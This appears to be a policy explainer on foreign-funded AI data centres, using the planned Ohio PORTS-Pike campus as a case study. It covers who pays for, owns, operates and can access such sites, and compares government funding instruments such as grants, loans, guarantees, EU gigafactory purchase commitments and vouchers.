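# Public Support and Access Verification for Foreign-Funded AI Infrastructure

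## What is foreign-funded AI infrastructure, and who can reach the technology in it?

AI infrastructure means data centres with advanced AI chips, and the power supply and networks those chips need. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for customers. It is foreign-funded when investors or governments from another country supply much of the money, through equity, loans, guarantees or long-term contracts.

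Governments want these sites at home for the jobs and tax revenue, and because they expect their economies to depend on the computing done there. The sites are expensive, so many governments seek part of the money abroad. This raises a security concern, because advanced chips and the models that run on them have military and intelligence uses, and a government may not want another state, or a company under that state's influence, to use or study them. It therefore has to decide how much to help pay for a site and find out who can access the technology inside. Public debate tends to treat these as one question, assuming that whoever pays for a building can enter it.

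Four roles need separate names to keep the decisions distinct. The payer supplies the money. The owner holds title to the land, buildings or machines. The operator runs them day to day, and the user runs computing work on the chips. A large cloud company that builds a data centre with its own cash, for its own products, fills all four roles, but foreign-funded projects often divide them among several parties.

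### A planned campus in Ohio

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus would be in Pike County, southern Ohio, where the US government enriched uranium during the Cold War. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a 20-year lease on a data centre there that could grow to 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power plant. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026) ranks the project as the largest single AI data centre.

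Even the land under the Portsmouth data centre has more than one owner. *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to federal permitting officials from the developer, SB Energy, places the data centre on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places it on leased land at the federal site itself. OpenAI (2026) describes a project that spans both, which is probably right for the campus as a whole.

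Japan is to pay for most of the power. In July 2025 it agreed to invest up to $550bn in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) counts $33.3bn of that towards 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for the campus. Lenders have so far provided less than 6% of the $33.3bn. According to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026), the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, which the Japanese state owns, signed a loan of about $630m in April 2026, and private lenders brought the total to about $1.9bn. Japan's state export insurer, NEXI, insures the private loans. The borrower is an American company that invests in the gas project and in which JBIC holds equity.

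Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US energy* links the JBIC loan to the Ohio plant but reports that the US government expects to own the plant once it is built. Although the Commerce Department listed SB Energy as the operator, the company's securities filings state that no operator has been finally designated.

SB Energy, a US developer controlled by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank Group, will build, own and operate the data centre (NVIDIA, 2026). SoftBank will remain the controlling shareholder even if SB Energy sells shares to the public, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank-Linked SB Energy Files for U.S. IPO*. OpenAI, the tenant, will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and it expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

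NVIDIA, the American company whose chips will fill the site, guarantees part of the arrangement. Lenders to a project like this want confidence that the rent will be paid for 20 years. NVIDIA argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that the leading AI laboratories have fast-growing revenue but lack the credit record to give lenders that confidence on their own. NVIDIA's guarantee covers up to $105bn and takes effect in phases as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030.

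Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* cites people familiar with the deal who say that if OpenAI left, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price. Failing that, it would try to sell the site, and NVIDIA would make up any shortfall in value. On that account, NVIDIA guarantees the value of the buildings but not the rent. NVIDIA's own description is broader and includes defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a commitment on residual value. The company's wording deserves more weight than anonymous accounts, so it is fair to call NVIDIA a partial guarantor of the lease.

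Responsibility is also divided inside the data centre. NVIDIA's announcement names SB Energy as the operator, but its explanatory article describes OpenAI as building and operating the "AI factory" on the site, meaning the chips and the systems around them. The two statements are consistent if SB Energy runs the building and OpenAI runs the computers in it.

| Part of the project | Payer | Owner | Operator | User |
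|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | Lenders under Japan's trade pledge | US government (expected) | Not settled | The data centre; surplus power to the grid |
| Data centre buildings | SB Energy and its lenders, with NVIDIA's guarantee behind part of the debt | SB Energy, under SoftBank's control | SB Energy | OpenAI |
| Chips and computing systems | OpenAI, possibly with credit from NVIDIA | OpenAI, if it buys them as reported | OpenAI | OpenAI, and its customers indirectly |

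All of this is still a plan. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the developer telling investors that it has no data centre in operation, and construction at the Ohio site had not begun at that time. SB Energy has also considered delaying its share sale, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Dennis Wamsted, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, told reporters in a story carried by Mint that he doubts the gas plants will come close to their advertised size. But the contracts and announcements already set out the division of roles, which would be the same if the project were a tenth of the size.

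### What a data centre contains and what it costs

An AI data centre is a set of large halls full of racks. Each rack holds AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), along with ordinary processors, memory and the cables and switches that let thousands of chips work on one task. The data centre also has cooling equipment, transformers that step down the voltage, backup power, and software that controls all of it. Developers call everything except the computing equipment "land, power and shell".

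Cooling and electrical losses take a good deal of a data center's electricity. The Ohio campus is planned to have at least 10 gigawatts of generation to supply 8 gigawatts to its computing equipment. Because of this difference, NVIDIA and OpenAI quote capacity in "IT gigawatts".

The Ohio figures give a rough breakdown of the cost. NVIDIA expects each generation of its systems to bring in $150bn to $200bn for the first 4.25 gigawatts, or $35bn to $47bn per gigawatt. At that rate, one set of chips for the full 8 gigawatts would cost about $280bn to $375bn. SiliconANGLE puts the lease and certain construction costs at $250bn and expects the chips to take the total past $500bn (*Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*, 2026). The gas plant adds $33.3bn and the transmission lines add $4.2bn.

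By those numbers, chips account for a little over half of the money, land and buildings about two-fifths, and power about 6%. The $250bn for land and buildings is the least reliable figure. It is based on leases, which include the developer's interest and profit, so it probably overstates what the buildings cost, and it may also include some power charges. Correcting the overstatement would raise the chips' share.

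The chips' share of the total cost rises further over time. The buildings should last for the whole lease, but NVIDIA expects the tenant to replace the chips several times over 20 years. One replacement at the same price would bring the chips to roughly two-thirds or more of the total. A government that helps pay for the buildings and wiring is therefore funding the cheaper, longer-lived part of the project, while someone else pays for the sensitive technology, which arrives later.

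Few countries can afford such sums alone. The reported total for the Ohio campus is close to the entire $550bn that Japan promised, which is about 12% of annual output in one of the world's largest economies. At the same rates, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $70bn to $80bn. A country with an annual output of $500bn would spend around 15% of it on that campus, and would have to pay for chips again a few years later.

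Currency adds to the difficulty, because buyers pay for most advanced chips in dollars. Even Japan has had to look for dollars. Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* reports that the Japanese finance ministry plans to raise money from foreign banks because the pledge requires so many.

A handful of companies can pay for projects on this scale out of their own business. S&P Global Ratings expects the largest cloud companies to invest more than $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2027 (Basil, 2026, *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*). Most of those companies are American. A government outside the United States that wants a large site usually has to attract one of them, borrow, or find a wealthy foreign partner, and each choice brings a foreign party into the project.

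### The forms that foreign capital takes

Direct equity is the simplest form. The investor buys shares in the company that owns the site and receives a share of the profits and, usually, voting rights. A majority holder, such as SoftBank in SB Energy, can appoint the board and so control the company. A minority holder's rights depend on its contract, which may provide a board seat or only a dividend.

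An investor can also invest indirectly, through a fund. Usually the investors are limited partners, who contribute capital and share the returns, while a general partner chooses and manages the investments. State-owned investors such as sovereign wealth funds often invest this way. How passive such a stake is depends on its terms, since a side agreement can give a limited partner a seat on an advisory committee, early information about deals or the right to invest directly alongside the fund.

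Lenders receive interest and repayment but have no vote. SB Energy reports more than $17bn from over 25 banks and other lenders, including Japanese, Canadian, French, German, Spanish and Australian institutions. Loan contracts normally require the borrower to send lenders financial and construction reports. They may also give lenders a claim on the assets if the borrower defaults, so a foreign lender can become an owner without intending to.

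A guarantor promises to pay if someone else does not, and may never have to pay anything, which can make it hard to identify who is funding a project. For gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania under the same Japanese pledge, JBIC is lending $1.54bn of a $4.61bn package. Citibank and JPMorgan Chase supply the rest, with a guarantee from Japan's state insurer that leaves Japan carrying the risk. The whole package counts towards the Japanese pledge, although American banks provide most of the money.

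Suppliers also give guarantees to sell their products. NVIDIA's support for a site in Ohio requires the site to use only NVIDIA's systems. That support is domestic capital because the company and the site are both American, but the same promise to a data centre in Europe or Asia would be foreign capital with that condition attached.

A long lease also works as finance, because the developer can use the signed lease to borrow from banks against future rent, even if the tenant pays nothing at first. SB Energy had revenue of $138.7m in the first half of 2026 and a backlog of about $439bn, of which data centres account for $430bn, so nearly all its value to a lender comes from such contracts. If the tenant is a foreign company, its lease is a form of foreign capital, and the only form that automatically includes the right to use the building.

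Finally, one state can pledge money to another. The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the governments of Japan and the United States (2025) sets out how the $550bn is to flow:

1. An investment committee, with the US Commerce Secretary in the chair, consults a committee of officials from both countries and recommends a project to the US president.
2. The president selects the project, and Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money.
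3. The United States sets up a separate company for the investment and manages it as general partner.
4. The two governments split the cash equally until each has received an agreed amount, which covers repayment of the principal over no more than 20 years plus interest. After that the United States takes 90%.

Japan may decline to fund a project, but it would then lose the interest component of its payments until the United States had recovered the missing sum, and the president could raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, so Japan's main incentive to keep its promise is to avoid these penalties, especially the tariffs. Takahide Kiuchi, a former member of the Bank of Japan's policy board, has written that the financing structure appears to favour the United States heavily.

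### How someone reaches the technology

A person or company can reach the technology in a data centre by several routes. Some let them use the chips, others give them knowledge of how the site works, and one gives them a complete copy of an AI model.

Board and information rights belong to the owner's side of the business. A director sees budgets, construction plans, supplier contracts and tenants' names, and votes on whom to hire and whom to lease to. A shareholder or lender without a seat may still receive regular reports. These rights don't give anyone physical access to chips, but they can reveal how a site is designed and who its customers are. A board with a foreign majority can also replace the managers who make the other decisions.

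Someone who can enter the building can see its layout and handle equipment, and in the worst case could remove a part, attach a device or plug into a network port. The building's operator, which in Ohio would be SB Energy, controls the doors and records who passes through them. Others would enter under contract. OpenAI has disclosed that it and NVIDIA are working together on design, testing and commissioning. NVIDIA's engineers would therefore learn a great deal about the site because the company supplies its systems, whether or not it had also given a guarantee.

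Technicians, system administrators and outside contractors hold passwords and keys as part of their jobs, and they keep what they learn when they change employers. An investor with no rights of its own can still second employees to a project or recommend a contractor. A foreign government that has invested nothing in the project can also pressure someone who works there.

Remote access means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting it, without possessing the chips. The customer, who may be on another continent, opens an account, uploads programs and data, and receives the results over a network. A customer that rents enough chips can train a powerful model and download it, which provides much of the benefit of owning the chips. Someone who only types questions into ChatGPT gets far less, because they receive only the answers, although a determined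 customer can collect answers in bulk and train an imitation of the model on them.

The most damaging way for an AI company to lose its technology is for someone to copy its model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with fairly standard software they make up the model. Even a trillion of them fit on one or two portable drives. An administrator of the machines that store the weights, or an intruder who gains administrator rights, can copy them and keep running the model elsewhere even after losing access to those machines.

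Building systems are the access route that outsiders most easily overlook. Software runs the cooling, power distribution, cameras and locks, and the building's operator or its contractors manage that software, often remotely. Whoever controls it can't use it to read the models, but can stop the computers by cutting the cooling and can tell from power records roughly when a tenant is running heavy work. A tenant depends on its landlord to prevent this, however well it secures its own machines.

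### Large stakes with no access, and access with no stake

Japan's government is the clearest example in the Ohio project of a funder without access to the technology. It has promised more money than any other government in the project, and through JBIC it holds shares in the company that invests in the power plant. But the American side chooses the investment and manages the vehicle that holds it. Japan has officials on an advisory committee, the first option to supply equipment where feasible, and a share of the cash. Its money pays for a gas plant, which contains no AI chips. On the published terms, Japan's government could provide the full $33.3bn and still have no right to enter the data centre next door or rent computing time there.

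SoftBank is also Japanese, but its position is very different because it controls the company that will run the campus's doors, power distribution and cooling. An official who recorded only that "Japan" was funding the campus would miss this difference in access.

Conversely, a tenant can use the technology without owning any shares. OpenAI does have a financial stake, since it and SoftBank each invested $500m in SB Energy in 2026, and OpenAI also holds warrants (rights to buy shares) worth about $5.5bn. But its use of the chips comes from the lease and would continue unchanged if it sold every share. If OpenAI left, NVIDIA expects that the capacity could go to "another qualified tenant" from its worldwide customer base, which includes cloud companies, AI laboratories and startups. That tenant could run the most advanced chips in the building and hold the weights of any model it trained there,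 without owning any part of the project. NVIDIA does not define "qualified", and in a commercial lease the word normally refers to the ability to pay.

The amount of funding and its country of origin are thus poor guides to access. A government that relied on them would focus on the Japanese lenders behind the gas plant and might never look at a replacement tenant. Checking only the publicly funded part has a similar weakness. The gas plant is funded through the Commerce Department, but SB Energy expects no federal financing for the data centre, so the check would cover the turbines but not the chips.

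An access check is any procedure that establishes who can enter a facility or use, control or learn from its technology. The check is separate when officials base it on its own evidence, regardless of who supplied the money or whether a government subsidises the project. That evidence includes the lease and its subletting terms, the list of people with administrator rights, the door and network logs, the building maintenance contracts, and the identity of each customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. A bank's credit report on the tenant does not show who has access, and neither does the fact that an investor comes from an allied country. A separate check can clear a foreign investor as readily as it can stop a domestic customer, so the case for it does not depend on distrust of foreign money.

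Two existing bodies of law do part of this work. One is investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. Screening begins with an investment, so it usually doesn't cover a foreign customer that only rents computing time.

Export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods and technology to particular countries, buyers and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applies them to advanced AI chips. Because these controls apply to the chip itself, regardless of where the funding came from, they suit shipments across a border but are harder to apply to remote access, where nothing is shipped.

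## How can a government help to pay for AI infrastructure?

A government that uses separate evidence to check access can choose its form of support on financial grounds. It can choose from about nine instruments, and most national programmes combine several.

Headline sums are a poor way to compare these instruments. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) describes a $26.5bn package for power companies in Georgia and Alabama. In its 2025 Compute Roadmap, the UK government promised up to £2bn for computing. The American figure is about ten times larger, but the borrowers have to repay it with interest, while the UK government will not get most of its money back. A fair comparison should cover what the state gives, what it receives, when it spends the money and who takes the loss if the site works but too few customers rent it at the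 price its owner hoped for.

| Instrument | What the state gives | What it receives | When it spends | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cash for part of the cost | Conditions on what the company builds, but no repayment | During construction | The owner, and the state up to the size of the grant |
| Tax relief | Tax it would have collected | Later taxes on the site, if the relief attracted it | When the company buys equipment or makes a profit | Mostly the owner |
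| Loan | Cash at low interest | Repayment with interest | During construction | The owner first, then the state |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay the lender | A fee | Only after a default | The owner first, then the state |
| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy computing time | Computing time | Once the site works | The owner, for whatever it cannot sell elsewhere |
| Public equity | Cash for shares | Dividends, votes and part of any sale price | At the time of investment | The state alongside other shareholders |
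| State-owned computer | The full cost | The machine | During construction, then every year | The state |
| Vouchers for users | Part of the users' bills | Whatever research and products the users make | As they use the chips | The owner |
| Land, grid and planning help | Sites, connections and permits | Rent or conditions | Early, often with little cash | Often other electricity customers |

### Grants

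A grant is cash that the recipient keeps. The government usually pays a fixed share of eligible costs, in instalments, as the company reaches construction milestones. If the project then attracts too few customers, a company that met the grant's conditions does not have to repay it. The most the government can lose is the full grant, an amount it knows when it signs.

Japan has used grants to build up domestic suppliers of AI computing. In April 2024 its industry ministry agreed to pay Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, up to ¥50.1bn (about $330m at the time), roughly half the cost of a large purchase of AI chips. Because the company pays the rest, it has enough of its own money at stake to care whether it will have customers.

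In 2024, Canada set aside up to C$700m for the AI Compute Challenge. *Investments in AI Infrastructure*, a survey by the Global Network Initiative (a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups), describes it as a fund to encourage private data centres that specialise in AI. The survey also lists a $4bn Brazilian fund that covers AI infrastructure among other things, and a $1bn South Korean fund for local chip manufacturers. These totals do not show how much each government expects to get back, so they cannot be ranked against one another.

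A grant to a company with foreign shareholders raises the value of their shares. A government can limit this by requiring the company to return part of the grant if profits exceed an agreed level, though this makes the offer less attractive.

### Tax relief

Governments use two main forms of tax relief for data centres. An exemption removes a tax altogether, most often the sales tax on equipment. Accelerated depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit sooner than usual. The company pays about the same tax in the end, but later, so the relief works like an interest-free loan.

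Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres and exempts qualifying sites from sales tax on their equipment. The state legislature's auditors put the lost revenue at $928m in the 2023 budget year. NVIDIA's figures for the Ohio campus imply $35bn to $47bn of computing systems per gigawatt. At Virginia's basic rate of 5.3%, exempting one gigawatt would cost the state $1.9bn to $2.5bn. It would lose about as much again, without a new vote by legislators, each time the tenant replaced worn-out or outdated chips.

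Accelerated depreciation costs a government much less than it first appears to. Since 2025 US law has again let companies deduct the full cost of computing equipment in the year they install it. At a tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $1bn of chips takes $210m off its federal tax bill at once. The standard schedule would spread the same deduction over six tax years. If capital costs the company 8% a year, having the money early is worth about $26m. Only a company with large taxable profits can use the whole deduction immediately, which favours established cloud companies over new developers.

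If the site has no customers, the owner bears most of the loss. The state has already given up the tax on the equipment, but the tax relief on profits costs it nothing because there are no profits to tax.

### Loans

A government loan gives the borrower cash at a lower interest rate than a bank would charge. The largest lender of this kind for AI is the US Department of Energy's Office of Energy Dominance Financing, which finances power plants and transmission lines but does not lend to data centres. It has more than $300bn of lending authority across four programmes, according to Mondaq's *DOE's New Strategic Plan Sets An Expansive Course For Energy Dominance Financing*, and intends to commit a further "hundreds of billions" of dollars by 2030.

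The Georgia and Alabama loans are, in effect, partly a gift. The department expects them to cut the borrowers' interest bill by more than $300m a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*. That is about 1.1% of the amount lent. Much of the saving costs the Treasury no cash, because the federal government can borrow more cheaply than a power company. Taxpayers provide it by taking on the risk that the company will not repay.

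That risk is small for a regulated utility, which can usually recover its costs from its customers with the regulator's consent, so the customers carry the demand risk instead. In July 2026 the department lent AEP Texas, a transmission company, up to $3.26bn for about 100 projects covering some 2,800 miles of line. The company expects as much as 41 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, largely from data centres (Latitude Media). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) estimates that the cheap loan will save more than a million households and businesses $685m over 30 years, which is less than $23 a year each. If the data centres did not arrive, those customers could have to pay for unneeded lines, and the cost could easily exceed the saving.

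Lenders protect themselves by making the owners put money in first. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) offered $17.5bn in loans to buy major parts for ten nuclear reactors at up to five sites. At each site, Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, and a partner utility must each commit $500m before they can draw on the loan. If the five loans are equal, each site has $3.5bn of debt and $1bn of equity, so the parts could lose about 22% of their value before the government lost anything.

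The loans are conditional, meaning the department intends to lend but has not signed final contracts. Officials quoted by S&P Global said construction could begin in about five years and the reactors could supply power in the mid-2030s. Data-centre demand is the main reason for the renewed interest in nuclear power, but the chips that create today's demand will be several generations out of date by then.

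A long contract with a strong customer moves the demand risk off the state. In October 2026 the department offered the nuclear plant operator Constellation Energy up to $5bn to raise the output of its existing reactors by nearly 1.1 gigawatts. Google and Amazon have signed 20-year agreements that support almost all of that capacity, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026). Those contracts would still bind the two companies if AI demand fell, so the department's remaining risk is mostly that Constellation overspends or fails to finish the work. This loan is also conditional, but the department has already closed a $1bn loan to Constellation to restart an 835-megawatt plant in Pennsylvania, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025).

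### Loan guarantees

With a guarantee, a private lender usually provides the cash and the state promises to repay the loan if the borrower defaults. The lender can then charge a rate close to the government's own borrowing rate, and the state charges the borrower a fee. The state spends nothing at signing, so guarantees are popular with governments that are short of money.

The expected cost is the loan, times the probability of default, times the share that the state cannot recover, minus fees. Suppose a government guarantees a $10bn loan to a data-centre developer, puts the chance of default at 15% and expects to lose 60% of the loan if it happens:

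$10bn × 15% × 60% = $900m before fees.

An upfront fee of 2% would bring in $200m and leave an expected cost of $700m. The state would have to charge 9% to break even, and few borrowers would accept that. The expected cost depends heavily on the estimated chance of default and the share unrecovered. Before the fee, it would fall from $900m to $300m if the chance of default were 5%, and rise to $2.4bn if the chance were 30% and 80% went unrecovered.

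If a borrower defaults on a loan that the government has guaranteed, the amount the government can recover depends on the collateral. A building with a large grid connection should be possible to lease to another tenant, but chips lose value quickly and will be cheapest when many AI companies are in trouble. Guaranteeing a loan for buildings is therefore safer than guaranteeing the same amount of a loan for chips.

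The $900m is an average, not an amount the government would pay on this loan. Most probably it would pay nothing. In the bad case it would repay the lender $10bn and recover $4bn over several years. Such averages are useful to a government that guarantees many unrelated loans, since a few defaults then cost about what the fees and budget provisions cover. Guaranteeing loans for ten AI data centres does not spread the risk in the same way, because one fall in demand for computing could hit all ten borrowers at once.

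A government loan guarantee can lower the borrower's financing costs. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy guaranteed $1.6bn of borrowing by AEP Transmission, a sister company of AEP Texas, to rebuild nearly 5,000 miles of line in five states. T&D World's *AEP Secures DOE Loan Guarantee of $1.6 Billion* (2025) reports an estimated saving of $275m in financing costs over the life of the loan, about 17% of the amount borrowed. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page links the work to areas where data centres and industry are increasing electricity demand.

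That page calls the arrangement a loan, while the department's announcement calls it a guarantee. The difference matters less under this programme because the department usually guarantees loans from the Federal Financing Bank, which is part of the US Treasury. In that case the government both lends the money and guarantees its repayment.

A government can also withdraw a guarantee that it has announced but not completed. In July 2025 the US Energy Department cancelled $4.9bn of support for Grain Belt Express, a planned line to carry wind and solar power from the Midwest to eastern states, according to NewsNation's *Energy Department offers $1.6 billion loan guarantee to upgrade transmission lines*. It is therefore risky for a developer to rely on a conditional offer when it signs other contracts.

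### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a government's promise, made before construction, to buy a set amount of computing time. The government pays nothing until the computing time is available, but the developer can borrow against the future income, much as SB Energy does with OpenAI's lease in Ohio.

The EU's largest AI infrastructure programme relies on the purchase of computing time. The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", data centres that are each several times larger than the most powerful public AI computer in Europe. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and European states buy supercomputers, runs the tender. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an article from a European think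 tank, explains that EU law also allowed an upfront contribution to the cost of the equipment, but the tender uses only the purchase of time. The private consortium must finance the whole site first.

The financial terms come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Chip numbers are in equivalents of the NVIDIA H100, an older AI chip.

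| Per project | Medium-scale (four planned) | Large-scale (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100m | €200m |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400m | Up to €800m |
| EU ceiling, both phases | €500m | €1bn |
| Equipment cost at which 17% reaches the ceiling | About €2.9bn | About €5.9bn |

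The EU's purchases for a project cannot exceed the project's ceiling or 17% of the cost of its computing infrastructure, whichever is lower. That cost includes chips, processors, storage, networks, racks, the cooling for them and the software needed to run the system. It excludes the building, general utilities, site preparation and running costs, which the consortium has to cover. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution.

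For a project with €5bn of equipment, an EU contribution of 17% would be €850m. With matching funds, public bodies would buy at least €1.7bn of computing time, or 34% of the equipment cost. A large-scale project could receive the full €850m because its ceiling is €1bn. A medium-scale project with the same equipment would be limited to €500m from the EU, so public purchases would total €1bn, or 20% of the equipment cost.

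A figure of €5bn is plausible. Under the tender, a full-size large-scale site is expected to supply at least 150 megawatts to its computers. At the cost per gigawatt that NVIDIA gives for its systems in Ohio, 150 megawatts of equipment would cost $5.3bn to $7bn. EuroHPC JU puts the investment at no less than €4bn to €5bn per gigafactory, including the parts that public money does not support.

The consortium has up to 18 months to get the first phase working and pass a technical audit, and the public buyers then pay in instalments over five years. The delay makes this money worth less to a company that has borrowed to build. If the whole €850m arrived in five equal payments, one at the end of each year of service, it would be worth about €680m on the first day of service to a consortium whose capital costs 8% a year. That is under 14% of the equipment cost. In guidance published before the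 tender, EuroHPC JU described raising the instalments to make up for the cost of capital, but the tender caps the EU's budget for each project at a fixed sum.

Much of the public money is not yet certain. The EU has committed €1bn for the first phase of all seven projects, with €100m for each of four projects and €200m for each of the other three. The other €4bn depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028, which member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed. The large-scale project in the example therefore has €400m of committed public money, half of it from the EU, while its equipment costs €5bn. If the later money does not come, a site could stay at the size of its first phase, which for a medium-scale project can be a third of the advertised number of chips.

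The Commission presents the programme as an investment of about €30bn, with up to €10bn of public money and at least €20bn from private investors. But on the day of the launch, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1bn of this was committed. The minimum match from member states brings the firm public total to about €2bn, or 7% of the €30bn.

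National pledges are less certain than their totals suggest. A state must pay if a project in its territory wins, but its pledge lapses if none does, although it may still choose to buy computing time from a site elsewhere. Five countries (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) are competing for the three large-scale projects, according to Agence Europe, so at least some of their pledges could go unspent.

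If too few other customers come, the consortium takes most of the loss. The public payments cover at most about a third of the equipment. The rest of the income has to come from companies, and Open Future notes that the tender lets large global cloud companies act as anchor customers. Their contracts could be a form of foreign capital, because a consortium can borrow against them.

The public buyers, by contrast, risk paying too much for computing time they can't use well. The price for each type of chip must stay the same for the whole contract, which can last up to six and a half years. When the second phase begins, the price per unit of performance must not be higher than in the original bid. This is weak protection, because new chips regularly make computing cheaper. The buyers do get more than bare machines. In the first phase of a medium-scale project, half the time they buy is on managed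 platforms for developers and half is on ready-to-use AI services for public bodies and small companies.

The tender has struggled to attract bids so far. It opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, and no consortium had applied by 22 October, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Bidders on large contracts rarely submit early, so the postponements are better evidence of difficulty. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December for large-scale projects and to 4 February 2027 for medium-scale ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives the large-scale deadline as 30 December. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable and said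 that member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts. The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had expected four or five interested groups in 2025 but received 77 proposals for 60 locations. A group can express interest at little cost, but to bid, a consortium must raise billions of euros based on public income that is partly conditional and starts more than a year after signing.

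Governments can make the same kind of promise for the grid. The US Department of Energy has a $2.5bn fund that it can use to sign contracts for part of the capacity of a new transmission line. The contract gives the developer an income to borrow against, and the department can resell the capacity once other users appear.

### Public equity

A government that buys shares in a company is paid after all the lenders if the company fails. In return, it receives dividends and part of the price if someone buys the company, so it can profit when a project succeeds. It also gets a shareholder's votes and access to information.

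Britain invests equity mainly in companies that need computing power. Its Sovereign AI fund, with up to £500m, invests in AI startups and offers them free time on public computers, grants for assets such as datasets, and help with visas. The government also plans to become an early customer of some of them, according to Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026). These investments help pay for data centres only when the startups use the money to rent chips.

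In 2025 South Korea tried to use equity to fund a national AI computing centre, seeking private partners while public bodies would hold 51% of the shares. Two rounds attracted no bidders. Companies objected to the public majority and to a clause that could have made them buy back the state's shares, which would have let the state recover its money at their expense if demand failed. To attract partners, the government accepted less control and more of the risk by reducing the public stake to below 30% and dropping the clause. A group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's technology services arm, then applied in October 2025.

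In the Ohio project, Japan's pledge pays for a gas plant, and the U.S. government will share the cash the plant generates. This gives the government something like equity, but it carries little of the financial risk because it has contributed little of the capital.

### State-owned computers

A government can also buy the machines, house them in a university or national laboratory and give researchers time on them. It is then the payer, the owner and often the operator. It pays the entire cost, so no private investor loses money if researchers don't use the machines.

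The UK has put most of its computing money into public supercomputers. Of the £2bn in its roadmap, £1bn is to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI computers, 20-fold by 2030, and up to £750m is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to UKRI, the public body that funds British research. The group includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. In January 2026 the government also promised to increase the capacity of the public supercomputer in Cambridge sixfold.

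The 20-fold target depends on chips getting better. Sovereign AI puts present capacity at a little over 5,500 GPUs, so the target is equivalent to about 110,000 of today's chips. With £1bn, the government could spend around £9,000 on each, including buildings and power, but advanced AI chips sell for several times as much. The plan can therefore work only if each new chip does the work of many current ones. That is likely by 2030, but it means the government has to buy late to get the best value.

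In December 2024 the EU chose seven sites for public "AI factories", which are smaller than the gigafactories and came before them. They cost €1.5bn in total, of which the EU pays half and national governments pay the rest (EUbusiness). The EU's share is about three times the 17% that it offers the gigafactories, because no private owner contributes or hopes to profit.

Ownership also commits the state to future spending. A publicly owned computer needs electricity and staff every year, and new chips after about five years to stay useful for AI. Governments tend to announce the purchase but leave the replacement to a later budget.

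### Vouchers for users

A government can pay part of users' computing bills instead of paying for a site. Researchers or small companies apply for vouchers, which they can spend with an approved cloud provider. The state spends only when someone uses the chips, so the provider bears the loss if nobody does. Vouchers don't help much in getting a new site built, because a bank won't lend against revenue from customers who may use them elsewhere.

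Canada's AI Compute Access Fund provides up to C$300m to help users pay for private cloud computing. The UK's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) sets aside up to £250m for cloud capacity to add to the government's public computers, and Sovereign AI has promised £250m of cloud credits to the startups it supports. These appear to be the same money, since the sums match.

When chips are scarce, a provider can raise its prices and keep part of the voucher's value. India limits this by setting the price before it applies the subsidy. Private companies bid to supply chips to a national marketplace, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. The marketplace is part of the IndiaAI Mission, for which the government approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25bn) in March 2024. By late 2025 the marketplace had more than 38,000 GPUs, and users paid an average of about ₹65 (less than one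 US dollar) an hour.

Vouchers can also send public money abroad, since the approved provider may be a foreign company. But they give the government a list of who has applied and for what purpose, which the other forms of support don't automatically provide.

### Land, grid and planning help

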